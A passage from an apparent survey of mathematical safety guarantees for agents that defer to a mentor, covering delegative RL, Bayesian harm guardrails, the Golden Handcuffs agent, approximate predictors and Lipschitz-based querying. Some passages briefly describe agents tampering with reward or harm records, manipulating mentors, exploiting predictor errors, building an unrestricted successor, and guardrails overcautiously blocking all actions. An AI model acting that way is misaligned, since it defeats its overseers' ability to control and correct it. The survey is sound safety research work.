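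The bound depends on the prior mass a second time when it has to hold in the true world rather than on average. If all the regret fell in one of the N worlds, regret there would be N times the average. Kosoy therefore multiplies the bound by N, which is the same as dividing it by w(μ) again.

### Ten hypotheses and a thousand

A larger η makes queries rarer but makes the agent more likely to delete the true hypothesis. Longer blocks reduce the loss from ending them but increase the loss from following a wrong hypothesis. Kosoy balances these effects by making η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and m grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4) when γ approaches 1. All four terms then shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4), while the bound on the number of queries grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

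The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the agent's planning horizon, in steps. If the horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, the regret bound falls to a tenth and the bound on queries rises tenfold, so the share of steps with queries can fall by a factor of 1,000. The designers must choose the discount factor γ in advance, because η and m depend on it.

For any one true world, both bounds also grow roughly as N^(3/2), with small logarithmic factors, where N is the number of hypotheses. Increasing N from 10 to 1,000 makes the regret bound about 1,300 times larger and the query bound about 2,300 times larger.

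An example with ε = 0.1, two actions, τ = 1 and the unspecified constant C set to 1 shows how demanding this is. With ten hypotheses, guaranteeing a regret of at most 0.1 requires 1/(1 − γ) to be about 550 billion steps, or 17 years at a thousand steps a second. With a thousand hypotheses, it requires about 1.7 × 10²⁴ steps, or roughly 50 trillion years. The agent may learn much faster than this worst-case bound suggests, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

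Avoiding traps takes far fewer queries than guaranteeing low regret. With ten hypotheses and η = 0.001, the chance of ever deleting the true hypothesis is at most about 1%, however long the agent runs. With a thousand hypotheses, η = 0.00001 gives the same protection, but in the imaginary run the limit on the expected number of queries, averaged over the hypotheses, rises from about 61,000 to 18 million.

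### How much of the safety comes from the mentor

The agent checks only whether the mentor might take an action, and it treats any such action as safe. It doesn't look for signs of danger. The prior lets the agent rely on the mentor's good judgement even on steps where it acts alone.

This makes the theorem sensitive to rare mistakes. Suppose the mentor is an experienced system administrator who deletes the wrong directory once in ten thousand commands. The true hypothesis then gives the mentor a positive chance of making the fatal deletion, so it no longer blocks the agent from doing the same. If a mistaken hypothesis makes the deletion look useful, the agent may carry it out.

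The mentor must be sane in every state, including strange ones the agent may reach by its own choices. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) calls even a slightly relaxed version of this requirement unrealistic for humans in the real world. The requirement that the mentor sometimes act optimally is also restrictive. For example, the theorem doesn't apply if the best surgical technique is one no human surgeon would ever try.

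The pessimistic agent's safety bound needs no assumptions about the mentor and covers far more worlds, but Kosoy's theorem gives stronger guarantees within its narrower class. It covers all traps at once, however hard they are to describe, and guarantees near-optimal performance at a stated rate, whereas Cohen and Hutter guarantee only that the agent eventually matches its mentor. Kosoy's result is more useful for a well-understood machine with a very reliable operator, but it offers no protection against dangers that the operator might also overlook.

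### Corrupted rewards and disasters already under way

Kosoy's 2017 post also allows for corrupt states, in which the reward signal and the mentor's advice are unreliable. An agent might enter one by tampering with its own reward or manipulating its mentor. If the mentor never enters a corrupt state from an uncorrupted one, and some nearly optimal action always avoids corrupt states, the agent's regret still shrinks as (1 − γ)^(1/4). MIRI, which supported the work, announced in *New paper* (2019) that under certain assumptions the agent will never have its reward or advice channel corrupted. "Never" is slightly too strong, since the agent may still delete the true hypothesis.

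A mentor who never loses long-run value must already be able to prevent every preventable catastrophe, so the agent isn't needed to prevent them. A follow-up post, *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL*, relaxes this assumption about the mentor. It divides the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. In a dangerous state, a catastrophe may occur at each step with a small probability δ until the agent reaches safety, and the mentor may also make fatal choices at about that rate.

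In the post's example, reaching safety requires entering a code of n binary digits, and confirming a wrong code is fatal. The mentor presses keys at random until a code is complete. The mentor then confirms it with probability ε if it is right and only δ if it is wrong, and otherwise erases the last digit. Suppose n = 40 and δ = 40⁻⁵, or about one in a hundred million. Working alone, the mentor needs roughly 2⁴⁰ steps, about a trillion, and will almost certainly confirm a wrong code first. Someone who knew the code could enter it in about 40 steps, with a risk of disaster of around four in ten million.

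The agent enters likely codes and leaves the mentor to confirm the right one, which may take the mentor several chances. As n grows, with δ and 1 − γ shrinking at suitable rates, the agent's probability of disaster goes to zero while the mentor's goes to one. This improves on the original theorem, because the agent succeeds where its mentor would fail. But the agent can find the code only because its prior has narrowed 2ⁿ possible codes to N. The bound also shrinks slowly, in proportion to n^(−1/4). Ignoring the constant, it is 0.4 at 40 digits and reaches 0.01 only at 100 million digits.

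*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* includes Kosoy's description of this approach, which is to solve a heavily simplified problem and then relax its assumptions. An earlier version of delegation required the mentor to choose the best action more often than any other action. Kosoy says a later protocol, HTDL, makes weaker assumptions than delegative reinforcement learning.

### Beyond a finite list

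Kosoy also shows that the list of hypotheses can be countably infinite. Regret then goes to zero for each hypothesis on the list as γ approaches 1, but the theorem gives no rate, so the guarantee has no deadline, as with the pessimistic agent.

Another approach replaces N with a measure of how much the hypotheses differ. *Dimensional regret without resets* proves a regret bound that can cover infinitely many hypotheses. The bound depends partly on how many observations can still surprise an agent that has fitted all the earlier ones. A million hypotheses that differ only in one smoothly varying number might then give a bound little larger than a few hypotheses would. Regret shrinks roughly as (1 − γ)^(1/2), much faster than in the delegative theorem. However, the result assumes a world without traps, and extending it to delegation was a goal of the post. That extension could require a better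 mentor, because the proof assumes that long-run value can't be lost, even through bad luck.

Allowing infinitely many states causes a different problem. Suppose an agent may choose a or b as often as it likes before taking a third action, c, which commits it. It then receives rewards for as many steps as it waited, at a frequency equal to the share of its earlier choices that were correct. The correct choice is a in one possible world and b in the other. A single wrong choice loses only about one step's reward, so a mentor who avoids only large irreversible losses may toss a coin between a and b each time. The agent then sees the same things in both worlds until it commits, and by then it can't change its earlier choices. No number of queries to the mentor can therefore help the agent, even if it has only two hypotheses and one of them is true.

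## Can Bayesian safety bounds hold at finite times and with limited computing?

Cohen and Hutter's agent is far too slow to run, and there is no bound on how long it takes to become useful. Kosoy's theorem gives such a bound, but only for a small set of hypotheses about the world. Later work keeps the very large set of hypotheses and studies what a designer can still guarantee at a given step, and how much of that guarantee remains when a trained model replaces the exact posterior.

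### Checking one action at a time

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail, a program that estimates the probability of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit. The agent can be of any kind.

They compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the member who is right, but the highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's estimate. The guardrail likewise takes the highest estimate from a set of world-models, after leaving out those that the evidence has made very improbable.

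The guardrail ranks all models by posterior probability to find the credible ones. A model is credible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and every model ranked above it. Suppose three models have posteriors of 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04, and put the chance that a proposed action causes harm at 1%, 2% and 30%. With α = 0.05, the third model is excluded because 0.04 is less than 0.05 × 1, and the guardrail's estimate is 2%. With α = 0.03, that model is included and the estimate is 30%.

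If α is below δ·w(μ), then with probability at least 1 − δ the following holds at every step and for every action the agent might propose:

P(harm in the true environment) ≤ the highest P(harm) in any credible model

The proof reuses the martingale inequality behind Cohen and Hutter's theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior on the true model never falls below δ·w(μ), so it stays above α. Any model with a posterior of at least α is credible, because the combined posterior in the definition can't exceed 1. The true model is therefore always in the credible set, so the highest estimate in the set is at least the true model's estimate.

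Here α has the same role as 1 − β for the pessimistic agent, but the condition has no factor c_E. The guardrail needs no twin worlds because every world-model already gives a probability of harm. Instead, the designers have to supply data that carry information about harm, though they don't have to write down a safety rule. The paper leaves how to produce such data to future work.

The paper's result for independent data is weaker in practice. If every observation is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the posterior eventually concentrates on the truth, which allows a simpler rule. The guardrail multiplies each model's posterior by the probability of harm it predicts, then uses the prediction of the model with the largest product. After some number N of observations this estimate is never too low, but nobody knows N in advance. Before then, the true model might have a posterior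 of 1% and predict harm with probability 90%, while a rival has a posterior of 99% and predicts 2%. The rival's product is larger, so the guardrail would estimate the probability of harm at 2%. Independence also usually fails for an agent, because its choices affect what it observes next.

Even the stronger bound applies to each action separately, not to the whole run. Over T steps, the chance of harm is at most δ plus T times the per-action limit. With δ = 0.05 and 25 steps, a limit of 0.2% per action keeps the total to at most 10%.

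Another difficulty is that an agent might tamper with the record of harm. One world-model may predict when harm occurs and another when the record shows harm, and no data can distinguish them while the record is accurate. If α is small enough, both models are very likely to stay credible until the record first becomes inaccurate. The guardrail can then block a first act of tampering if the true model counts tampering as harm.

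### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions, or "arms", with unknown payoffs. There are ten arms, and the agent can see which of ten possible features each arm has. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and random noise is added to each reward. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists, all with the same prior probability.

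If a reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The agent prefers high rewards, so its goal conflicts with its safety, much as a company's profit can conflict with safety. An episode also ends after 25 steps or if the guardrail blocks all ten arms. The researchers compared four guardrails, running 10,000 episodes at each setting.

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
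|---|---|---|
| Worst credible model | Highest estimate in the credible set | Depends strongly on α |
| Independent-data rule | Estimate from the model with the largest product | About as cautious as the worst-case rule with low α |
| Average | Mean over the posterior | No deaths at low limits, frequent deaths at higher ones |
| "Cheating" | True probability, which no real guardrail would know | Almost no deaths at low limits, many at a limit of 10% |

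With α near 1, the worst-case guardrail rarely blocked anything and the bandit often exploded. Blocking less increased the reward up to a point, but at a limit of 10%, early explosions began to reduce it. With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so explosions were rare and reward was low. At intermediate values of α, it behaved much like the average, sometimes with more explosions and less reward.

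The theorem applies only when α is near the cautious end of its range. For δ = 0.05, α must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. All 1,024 models are then credible at the start, including the one in which every feature counts. The explosion threshold is the expected average reward of the best arm, about 4.1. If every feature counts, an arm with three features has a 13% chance of exceeding this threshold. A guardrail with a limit of 10% therefore blocks every arm with three or more features. In about 57% of episodes, it blocks all ten arms before the agent makes its first choice.

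Raising α is risky, even though the guardrail's estimates were high enough much more often than the theorem requires. The successes came mostly from the less dangerous arms. For actions with a true 50% chance of explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor might help. The credible set came from an agent with a mentor. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) applied it to models of the mentor, for an agent that only imitates. For each action, their imitator finds the lowest probability that any credible model gives. It acts with those probabilities and queries the mentor with the remaining probability. If one model has the mentor choosing a and b with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and another has 0.5 and 0.5, the imitator takes a with probability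 0.5, takes b with probability 0.3 and queries with probability 0.2.

In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, the imitator chooses restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, who leave if its choices stop matching their tastes. It starts with 531,441 possible mentors and uses α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made 487 queries on average, about 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client ever left. They also prove that if the mentor acting alone would be unlikely to cause an event, the imitator's chance of causing it is limited too. The pessimistic agent lacks this guarantee, but the imitator aims only to match its mentor.

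### A large penalty instead of a worst case

Ebtekar and Cohen wanted an agent that could outperform its mentors and whose learning speed they could bound. Their "Golden Handcuffs" agent maximizes ordinary expected reward, averaged over all its world-models. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a reward of −M, where M is a large number that the designers choose. An agent used to good rewards is therefore cautious about anything new, because it could gain little and lose a great deal.

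A mentor takes the next step whenever the best expected value the agent can find is −1 or lower. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to receiving −M forever. Even if it would otherwise receive the maximum reward of 1, its expected value is 1 − (M + 1)p, which reaches −1 when p is 2/(M + 1). If M is 1,999, a probability of one in a thousand is enough for the mentor to take over.

The safety proof again uses false worlds, which are twins of the agent's models in which disaster follows an event E that has never happened. In Cohen and Hutter's proof, the twin of the true environment has to be in the agent's top set, so the bound depends on w(μ), the prior weight on the true environment. The new agent averages over all its models, so their twins count together. However the posterior is spread, the twins' combined weight is at least about 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program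 that recognises E. The safety result therefore doesn't depend on w(μ). If M is at least 2^(K + c), for a fixed constant c, the agent never causes E before a mentor has done so.

The guarantee that the new agent will never cause E is stronger than Cohen and Hutter's guarantee of a small probability, and its protection also fades more slowly. Their pessimistic agent loses its protection after a single harmless occurrence of E. If M is 1,000 times larger than the minimum, the new agent can't cause E itself until mentors have caused it 36 times.

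The prior on the truth comes back in the cost. If real rewards are never negative, the expected number of steps that the agent hands over for safety, over its whole life, is at most

M/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w(μ))

This bound doesn't grow with the horizon T. With γ = 0.99, w(μ) = 2⁻²⁰ and K + c = 10, M has to be 1,024 and the bound is about 1.4 million steps. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the bound. A more complicated world increases it much less, because w(μ) appears only inside a logarithm. Reducing w(μ) from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ makes the bound only 50 times larger, but would make Cohen and Hutter's safety bound about 10²⁹⁵ times larger.

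The agent also hands control to a mentor at random times to learn what its mentors' policies achieve. The probability of a handover at step t is t^(−1/3), and the mentor keeps control for a number of steps that grows with the logarithm of t. Over the first T steps, the expected number of these exploratory steps is of order T^(2/3)·log T. With γ = 0.99, the upper bound on mentors' exploration is about half of the first billion steps, but only 7% of the first trillion.

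The agent's performance then approaches or exceeds that of its best mentor. The number of steps at which it falls short by any fixed margin grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), so the share of such steps goes to zero. This gives a finite-time guarantee for a very broad class of worlds, but the time required is very long because the bound also grows with M². In the example above with a single mentor, T has to reach about 3 × 10²⁹ before the bound guarantees an average squared shortfall of 0.01, which is what a steady shortfall of 0.1 would give. Like the pessimistic agent's guarantee, this one measures performance from the agent's current position, so it doesn't account for traps the agent has already fallen into.

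Like the pessimistic agent, this one doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it can't achieve something that is simple to recognise but beyond every mentor's ability. Ebtekar and Cohen also warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, and that a mentor who later took control might be unable to stop it. The agent itself is uncomputable because its prior sets no limit on a world-model's running time.

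### Where an approximate predictor goes wrong

A practical agent would most likely replace the exact Bayesian mixture with a trained neural network. Such networks learn by reducing log loss, which is 1 bit when the predictor gave probability 1/2 to what happened, 2 bits when it gave 1/4, and so on. Let η be the trained network's extra log loss over a whole sequence, compared with the exact mixture.

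A small η allows large errors in rare environments. Li and Teng (2026) prove in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that, for predictors that observe but don't act, the extra squared prediction error is at most of order η when averaged over the prior, but can be of order η/w(μ) in a particular environment μ with prior w(μ). Suppose an environment always begins with a sequence that has a probability of one in a million under the mixture. A predictor could guess at random for 10,000 steps after that sequence and match the mixture everywhere else, which would add at most 0.01 bits to its average loss. In that environment, its total squared error over those steps would be at least 5,000, while the ideal mixture's total error would be at most about 14 if the environment's prior is also one in a million.

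Safety arguments of this kind depend on models with little weight, so small errors can matter a great deal. Suppose a Golden Handcuffs agent with M = 1,999 faces a 0.1% chance of receiving −M forever and otherwise expects a reward of 1. Its value is −1, so a mentor takes over. If a trained predictor instead puts the chance at 0.01%, the value is about 0.8 and the agent continues by itself. This error adds only 0.002 bits to the training loss, even if the agent faces this situation every time in training.

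Acting makes the problem worse, because the agent's plans determine which predictions matter. Suwandi measures this with a coverage factor κ, the largest factor by which the agent's policy makes a situation more common than it was in training. The extra prediction error in one environment can then be of order κη/w(μ), and it is this large in infinitely many computable environments. But the factor 1/w(μ) disappears if nothing the agent has seen before each prediction helps to tell the environments apart.

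A planner may also select the actions for which the predictor is wrong. In one of Suwandi's examples, an agent chooses between two actions at every step, and all sequences of actions but one lead to a final reward with probability 1/2. The remaining sequence leads to the reward with probability 1/4, but the predictor gives 3/4. If an episode has 20 steps and the training data come from random actions, this sequence occurs about once in a million episodes, and the error adds less than a millionth of a bit to the training loss. The planner picks this sequence because it has the highest predicted reward.

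### When approximation preserves decisions and deferrals

An approximate predictor can preserve the ideal agent's choice of policy if one policy is clearly better than the rest, but without a gap, a tiny error can reverse the choice. Suppose the agent chooses from a finite set of policies, total reward is between 0 and 1, and the best policy leads the next by Δ under the ideal mixture. Suwandi proves that exact planning with the approximate predictor still finds a best policy if the extra loss η is below Δ²/(2κ ln 2). For Δ = 0.1 and κ = 10, this limit is about 0.0007 bits.

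When training never covered some situations, κ is infinite and this result doesn't apply. Suwandi instead bounds the error in a policy's value by b, the chance of entering a poorly covered situation plus a term proportional to √η. Ignoring planning errors, a decision to hand over control doesn't change if the ideal value is more than (M + 1)b from the threshold. The factor M + 1 comes from the width of the reward scale, so a larger penalty requires a more accurate predictor.

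The designers could raise the threshold by (M + 1)b, so that the agent never misses a handover the ideal agent would make. But values can't exceed 1, and the original threshold is −1, so the agent would hand over every step unless (M + 1)b were below 2. With M = 1,999, that would require η to be below about 3 millionths of a bit, even if the training data covered the agent's policy perfectly.

These figures describe a decision at the start of an episode. Once the agent reaches a situation that occurs with probability p in training, the remaining error can be as large as η/p. The guarantee can therefore be weakest in dangerous situations, because they are often rare in training.

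Even if the approximate agent deferred exactly when the ideal agent did, that wouldn't make it safe. Suwandi's counterexample has two equally probable worlds. In one, action a gives a reward of 1 and action b gives 0, and in the other the rewards are reversed. The ideal agent expects 1/2 from either action and breaks the tie by taking a. The approximate agent takes b instead if its predictor slightly overestimates b's reward. With a handover threshold of 0, neither agent defers, yet in the world where a gives the reward, the ideal agent always succeeds and the approximate agent always fails. The outcomes are reversed in the other world, so the approximate agent does no worse on average. But a guarantee about the ideal agent in one particular world doesn't carry over to the approximate agent.

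No single program can stay close to the ideal mixture indefinitely, either. For any computable predictor, one can construct a computable sequence by always choosing a next symbol that the predictor gives probability at most 5/8. The ideal mixture gives that sequence some weight, so the predictor's extra loss grows at least linearly with the horizon. A fixed η can therefore hold only over a limited horizon or for a smaller class of worlds.

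In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose training a network to approximate the posterior over statements in ordinary language, then using the network as a guardrail. Their theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They argue that this chance is small because such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many queries, and their training method never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. The theorem measures harm by the ideal posterior rather than the true world, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing. It therefore doesn't rule out the errors that Li and Teng and Suwandi analyse, which can arise without coordination from a single badly learned situation.

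## How does a Lipschitz assumption limit the cost of mistakes?

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove a safety guarantee that relies on local generalization, the assumption that whatever the mentor did in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The guarantee doesn't require a prior or posterior over worlds.

The Lipschitz assumption limits the harm from each mistake, but not the number of mistakes the agent makes. The guarantee therefore also requires the mentor's behaviour to be simple enough to learn.

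### A survival problem with hidden payoffs

At each of T steps, the agent receives an input x, a list of n numbers describing its situation. It either chooses an action itself or asks the mentor, who shows the action that a fixed policy prescribes for x. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance that action y avoids catastrophe at that step. The product of the agent's payoffs is its chance of surviving the run, which it tries to keep close to the mentor's. If the mentor's payoffs over three steps are 1, 0.99 and 1, and the agent's are 1, 0.99 and 0.98, the mentor survives with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability about 0.97.

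The agent never observes a payoff, so it learns only from queries. For example, a driver who gets through a junction knows that no crash happened, but not whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

Hiding the payoffs makes the problem harder but strengthens the guarantee. Payoffs can't influence the agent's actions, so a single run satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumptions. The designers don't have to tell the agent which outcomes are catastrophic, just as designers using Cohen and Hutter's approach don't have to define the event they fear.

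### Local generalization

Let π be the mentor's policy, x the present input and x′ an earlier one. Local generalization then requires that, for every such pair,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The term μ(x, π(x)) is the safety of what the mentor would do now, and μ(x, π(x′)) is the safety of repeating now what the mentor did in x′. On the right, ‖x − x′‖ is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, and L converts distance into probability.

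Ordinary Lipschitz continuity bounds how much the safety of one action can differ between two situations, whereas local generalization bounds the difference in safety between two actions in the same situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show that the first implies the second if the mentor always takes the safest action. Let L be the Lipschitz constant and d the distance between the current input x and an earlier input x′. The action the mentor took in x′ is at most Ld less safe in x than it was in x′. In x′, it was at least as safe as the action the mentor would take in x, because the mentor chose the safest action available. The action the mentor would take in x is at most Ld less safe in x′ than in x. Copying the mentor's old action therefore loses at most 2Ld in safety, so local generalization holds with constant 2L.

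The mentor's actions can still change abruptly. A driver might pass a pothole on the left if it lies to the right of the lane's centre, and on the right if it lies to the left. The choice switches at the centre, but both options are about equally safe there, so copying the wrong one does little harm. But if a step forward is safe 5.1 cm from a ledge and fatal at 4.9 cm, L must be at least 5 per centimetre. If the change is instantaneous, no finite L is large enough and the assumption fails.

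The input can be any numerical description of the situation, so the distance between inputs need not be physical. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a description that recorded only size would violate the assumption, and a better description would place the two spots far apart. The theorem requires only that such a description exists and that the agent can measure distances in it, though real risks may not permit one.

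### Why smoothness alone fails

Local generalization alone isn't enough to keep an agent safe if the agent rarely asks its mentor for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell consider any agent that queries the mentor on a share of steps that goes to zero as the number of steps, T, grows. They prove that for each such agent, there are environments that satisfy local generalization and have a perfectly safe mentor, yet the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows the Lipschitz constant L and all the inputs in advance.

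The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is perfectly safe throughout. The other action is perfectly safe only at the two ends of the section, and its risk rises towards the middle as fast as L allows. With 1,000 sections and L = 1, that risk peaks at 1/2,000 and averages 1/4,000. Since both actions are safe at every boundary, the risk never jumps, and the safe action in one section gives no information about the next.

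Suppose the run lasts a million steps and the agent makes 100 queries. Even if every query falls in a different section, the agent can only guess in the other 900. About 900,000 inputs fall in those sections, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of them. Each of these 450,000 wrong guesses carries an average risk of 1/4,000, so the risks add up to about 112. The agent's chance of surviving is about e⁻¹¹², or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁹, while the mentor is certain to survive. The published proof uses looser constants, which put the agent's survival chance at no more than about e⁻⁷, or 1 in 1,100.

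Each guess carries a small risk, but the risk accumulates because about a thousand inputs fall in each section. Every section without a query reduces the agent's chance of survival by about 12%.

An agent with 1,000 queries could cover all 1,000 sections, but in a world with 10,000 sections its chance of survival would be about e⁻¹¹. Mistakes in extremely narrow sections do less harm. With a million sections, a wrong guess has a risk of at most one in two million, so even an agent that was always wrong would survive with a probability of at least 0.6. The proof therefore uses far more sections than queries but far fewer sections than steps. Such a number exists on long enough runs if the share of steps with queries goes to zero.

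### Why a simple mentor alone fails

The mentor in that construction may follow any of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, but Plaut, Zhu and Russell also prove that without local generalization, an agent fails even when its mentor is very simple.

Suppose the mentor takes action b on one interval of inputs and action a everywhere else. A learner only has to find the interval's two endpoints. Now drop the assumption of local generalization and suppose any departure from the mentor's action is fatal. Divide the line into 1,000 sections again, and let the interval be one of them, chosen at random.

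With 100 queries, the agent has at most a 10% chance of finding the right section. Over a million steps, about 1,000 inputs fall in it. An agent that hasn't found it might always take a, which is fatal the first time an input falls in that section. Or it might try b in some section it hasn't queried, which is fatal with probability 899/900. Either way, the total chance of catastrophe is about 90%, and it approaches 1 on longer runs if the share of steps on which the agent queries goes to zero.

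A high rate of agreement with the mentor does not protect the agent here. An agent that always took action a would match the mentor on 99.9% of steps, which makes this an easy problem by the usual standards of learning theory, but its mistakes on the other 0.1% would be fatal.

### When the agent asks

The agent in Plaut, Zhu and Russell combines an ordinary online learner with a check for unfamiliar inputs. The learner is an algorithm that predicts the mentor's action from earlier answers. At each step:

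1. The learner proposes an action for the current input.
2. The agent searches its stored examples for the nearest input at which the mentor took *that same action*.
3. If that input is more than a distance r away, or there is no such example, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise, it takes the proposed action.

The agent also queries at randomly chosen steps to train the learner.

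Suppose r is 0.05, and the mentor has taken a at 0.30 and b at 0.42. The next input is 0.40. If the learner proposes a, the nearest example of a is 0.10 away, which is more than r, so the agent queries. The example at 0.42 is closer, but it gives no evidence that a is safe. If the learner proposes b, the nearest example of b is 0.02 away, so the agent takes b without asking. This is a mistake if the mentor would have chosen a at 0.40, but local generalization limits the harm to 0.02L.

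The safety bound follows from this check. Whenever the agent's action differs from the mentor's, it is one the mentor took in a situation within distance r of the current one, so the agent's payoff is at most Lr below the mentor's. When the two actions match, the payoffs are equal. If the learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action at M steps, the agent's total payoff is therefore at most M·L·r below the mentor's.

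It remains to turn this sum into a bound on the chance of survival. Start with the product of the mentor's payoffs and replace them one at a time with the agent's. Each replacement lowers the product by at most the difference between the two payoffs, because all the other factors are at most 1. Any step at which the agent happens to be safer than the mentor only helps. Therefore,

extra chance of catastrophe ≤ M · L · r

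With 50 mistakes, L = 1 and r = 0.001, the agent's chance of survival is at most 5 percentage points below the mentor's.

### How many mistakes the learner makes

The number of mistakes depends on the class of policies that contains the mentor's policy. The theorem uses two of learning theory's measures of how difficult a class is to learn, and both are simplest when there are only two actions.

The VC dimension of a policy class is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign actions in every possible combination. For the interval policies above, it is 2, because any interval that contains the outer two of three inputs also contains the middle one.

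The Littlestone dimension of a policy class is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best learner by choosing inputs one at a time, even though some policy in the class gives every correct answer. It can be infinite for very simple classes. For example, if the mentor takes action a below some threshold and action b above it, an opponent can always pick an input in the middle of the range where the threshold might still lie, so the learner never stops making mistakes.

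Such an opponent must choose its inputs with perfect precision, and requiring the inputs to be σ-smooth can prevent this. Inputs are σ-smooth if no set of inputs ever has more than 1/σ times the probability that a fixed reference distribution gives it. With σ = 0.1, a region that holds 1% of the reference distribution can never receive more than 10% of the probability, so the opponent can't keep concentrating its inputs in smaller and smaller regions.

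The theorem requires either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with smooth inputs. Let d be the relevant dimension. If the learner saw the mentor's action at every step, it would make at most d mistakes in the Littlestone case and, up to constants, d log T + 1/σ in the VC case.

The learner actually trains only on random queries. If it trains on k of the T steps, the same limits apply to its mistakes on those k steps, with log k in place of log T. Because the agent picks these steps at random, they are representative of the run, so the whole run has about T/k times as many mistakes. For example, a learner that makes 20 mistakes on 1,000 training steps would make about 200 in a run of 10,000 steps.

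When there are more than two actions, the agent can run a separate learner for each action to predict whether the mentor would take it. The bounds on risk and queries then grow in proportion to the number of actions.

### Choosing how often to ask

A smaller r makes mistakes less harmful, but it also makes more inputs count as unfamiliar, which leads to more queries. Sometimes the learner proposes the mentor's action, but the agent queries anyway because its nearest example of that action is more than r away. The agent then adds the input to its stored examples. The inputs stored this way for one action are all more than r apart, so in a region of width D in n dimensions, there can be only about (D/r)ⁿ such queries for each action.

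Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that this argument does not apply to every query about an unfamiliar input. If the learner proposes a and the mentor answers b, the new example may lie close to an old example of b. Such queries need a separate limit, and there can be at most M of them because each one follows a wrong proposal.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues choose k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and r = T^(−1/(n+1)). For inputs on a line, n = 1. A run of 10,000 steps then has about 1,000 training queries and a distance threshold of 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 10 mistakes, and with L = 1 the extra chance of catastrophe is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. In general, the two bounds are roughly

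extra chance of catastrophe: L · T^(−1/(2n+2))

number of queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

With the settings in the earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell, the extra risk on a line shrinks as T^(−1/3) and the number of queries grows as T^(5/6). With the newer settings, the rates are T^(−1/4) and T^(3/4). Over 10¹² steps, the older settings give an extra risk of about 10⁻⁴ with queries at 1% of steps, while the newer ones give 10⁻³ with queries at 0.1%.

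The later paper also measures regret as the difference between the logarithms of the mentor's and the agent's chances of survival, which depends on the ratio of the two chances. This matters when the mentor is unlikely to survive. If the mentor survives with probability 0.01, the ordinary difference is at most 0.01, even if the agent is certain to die. A logarithmic difference of 0.1 means that the agent's chance is about 90% of the mentor's, whatever the mentor's chance is. However, the logarithmic bound has an extra factor of 1/μ₀, where μ₀ is the lowest payoff that any action can have, so it excludes actions that are certain to be fatal, which the bound on the ordinary difference allows.

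### The cost of dimension

The number of dimensions appears in the exponents, so it greatly affects how long the run must be. The table omits constants and logarithms and sets L to 1.

| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Steps for an extra risk of 0.1 | Queries in that run | Steps for an extra risk of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁴ | 10³ | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 10⁶ | 10⁵ | 10¹² |
| 5 | 10¹² | 10¹¹ | 10²⁴ |
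| 10 | 10²² | 10²¹ | 10⁴⁴ |

In ten dimensions, a mentor answering a thousand queries a second would take about 32 billion years to answer 10²¹ of them. Even the cart that balances a pole has a state described by four numbers: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rate of turn. With n = 4, the run would need 10¹⁰ steps and a billion queries.

The bounds weaken in high dimensions because covering the space takes far more examples. With r = 0.01, about 100 examples cover a line of length 1, but a ten-dimensional cube needs about 10²⁰. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues concede that in high dimensions their regret and query bounds grow only slightly more slowly than T. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same exponent in 2012 for agents that can recover from every error. The difficulty with high dimensions therefore comes from learning by similarity, and would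 remain even if every mistake were reparable. One remedy Plaut and colleagues suggest is to give the agent examples before it starts, so that it doesn't have to cover the whole space with queries.

On a line, where d = 1, including the missing factor d log T raises the number of steps needed for an extra risk of 0.1 from 10,000 to about two billion.

### A simpler agent for inputs on a line

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also give a bound with no unspecified constants for an agent that works only on a line. The agent divides the line into buckets of length 1/g, where g is a number the designers choose. It queries the mentor once in each bucket it visits and repeats that answer there. After T/g steps in one bucket, it splits the bucket in half and queries in whichever half has no answer yet.

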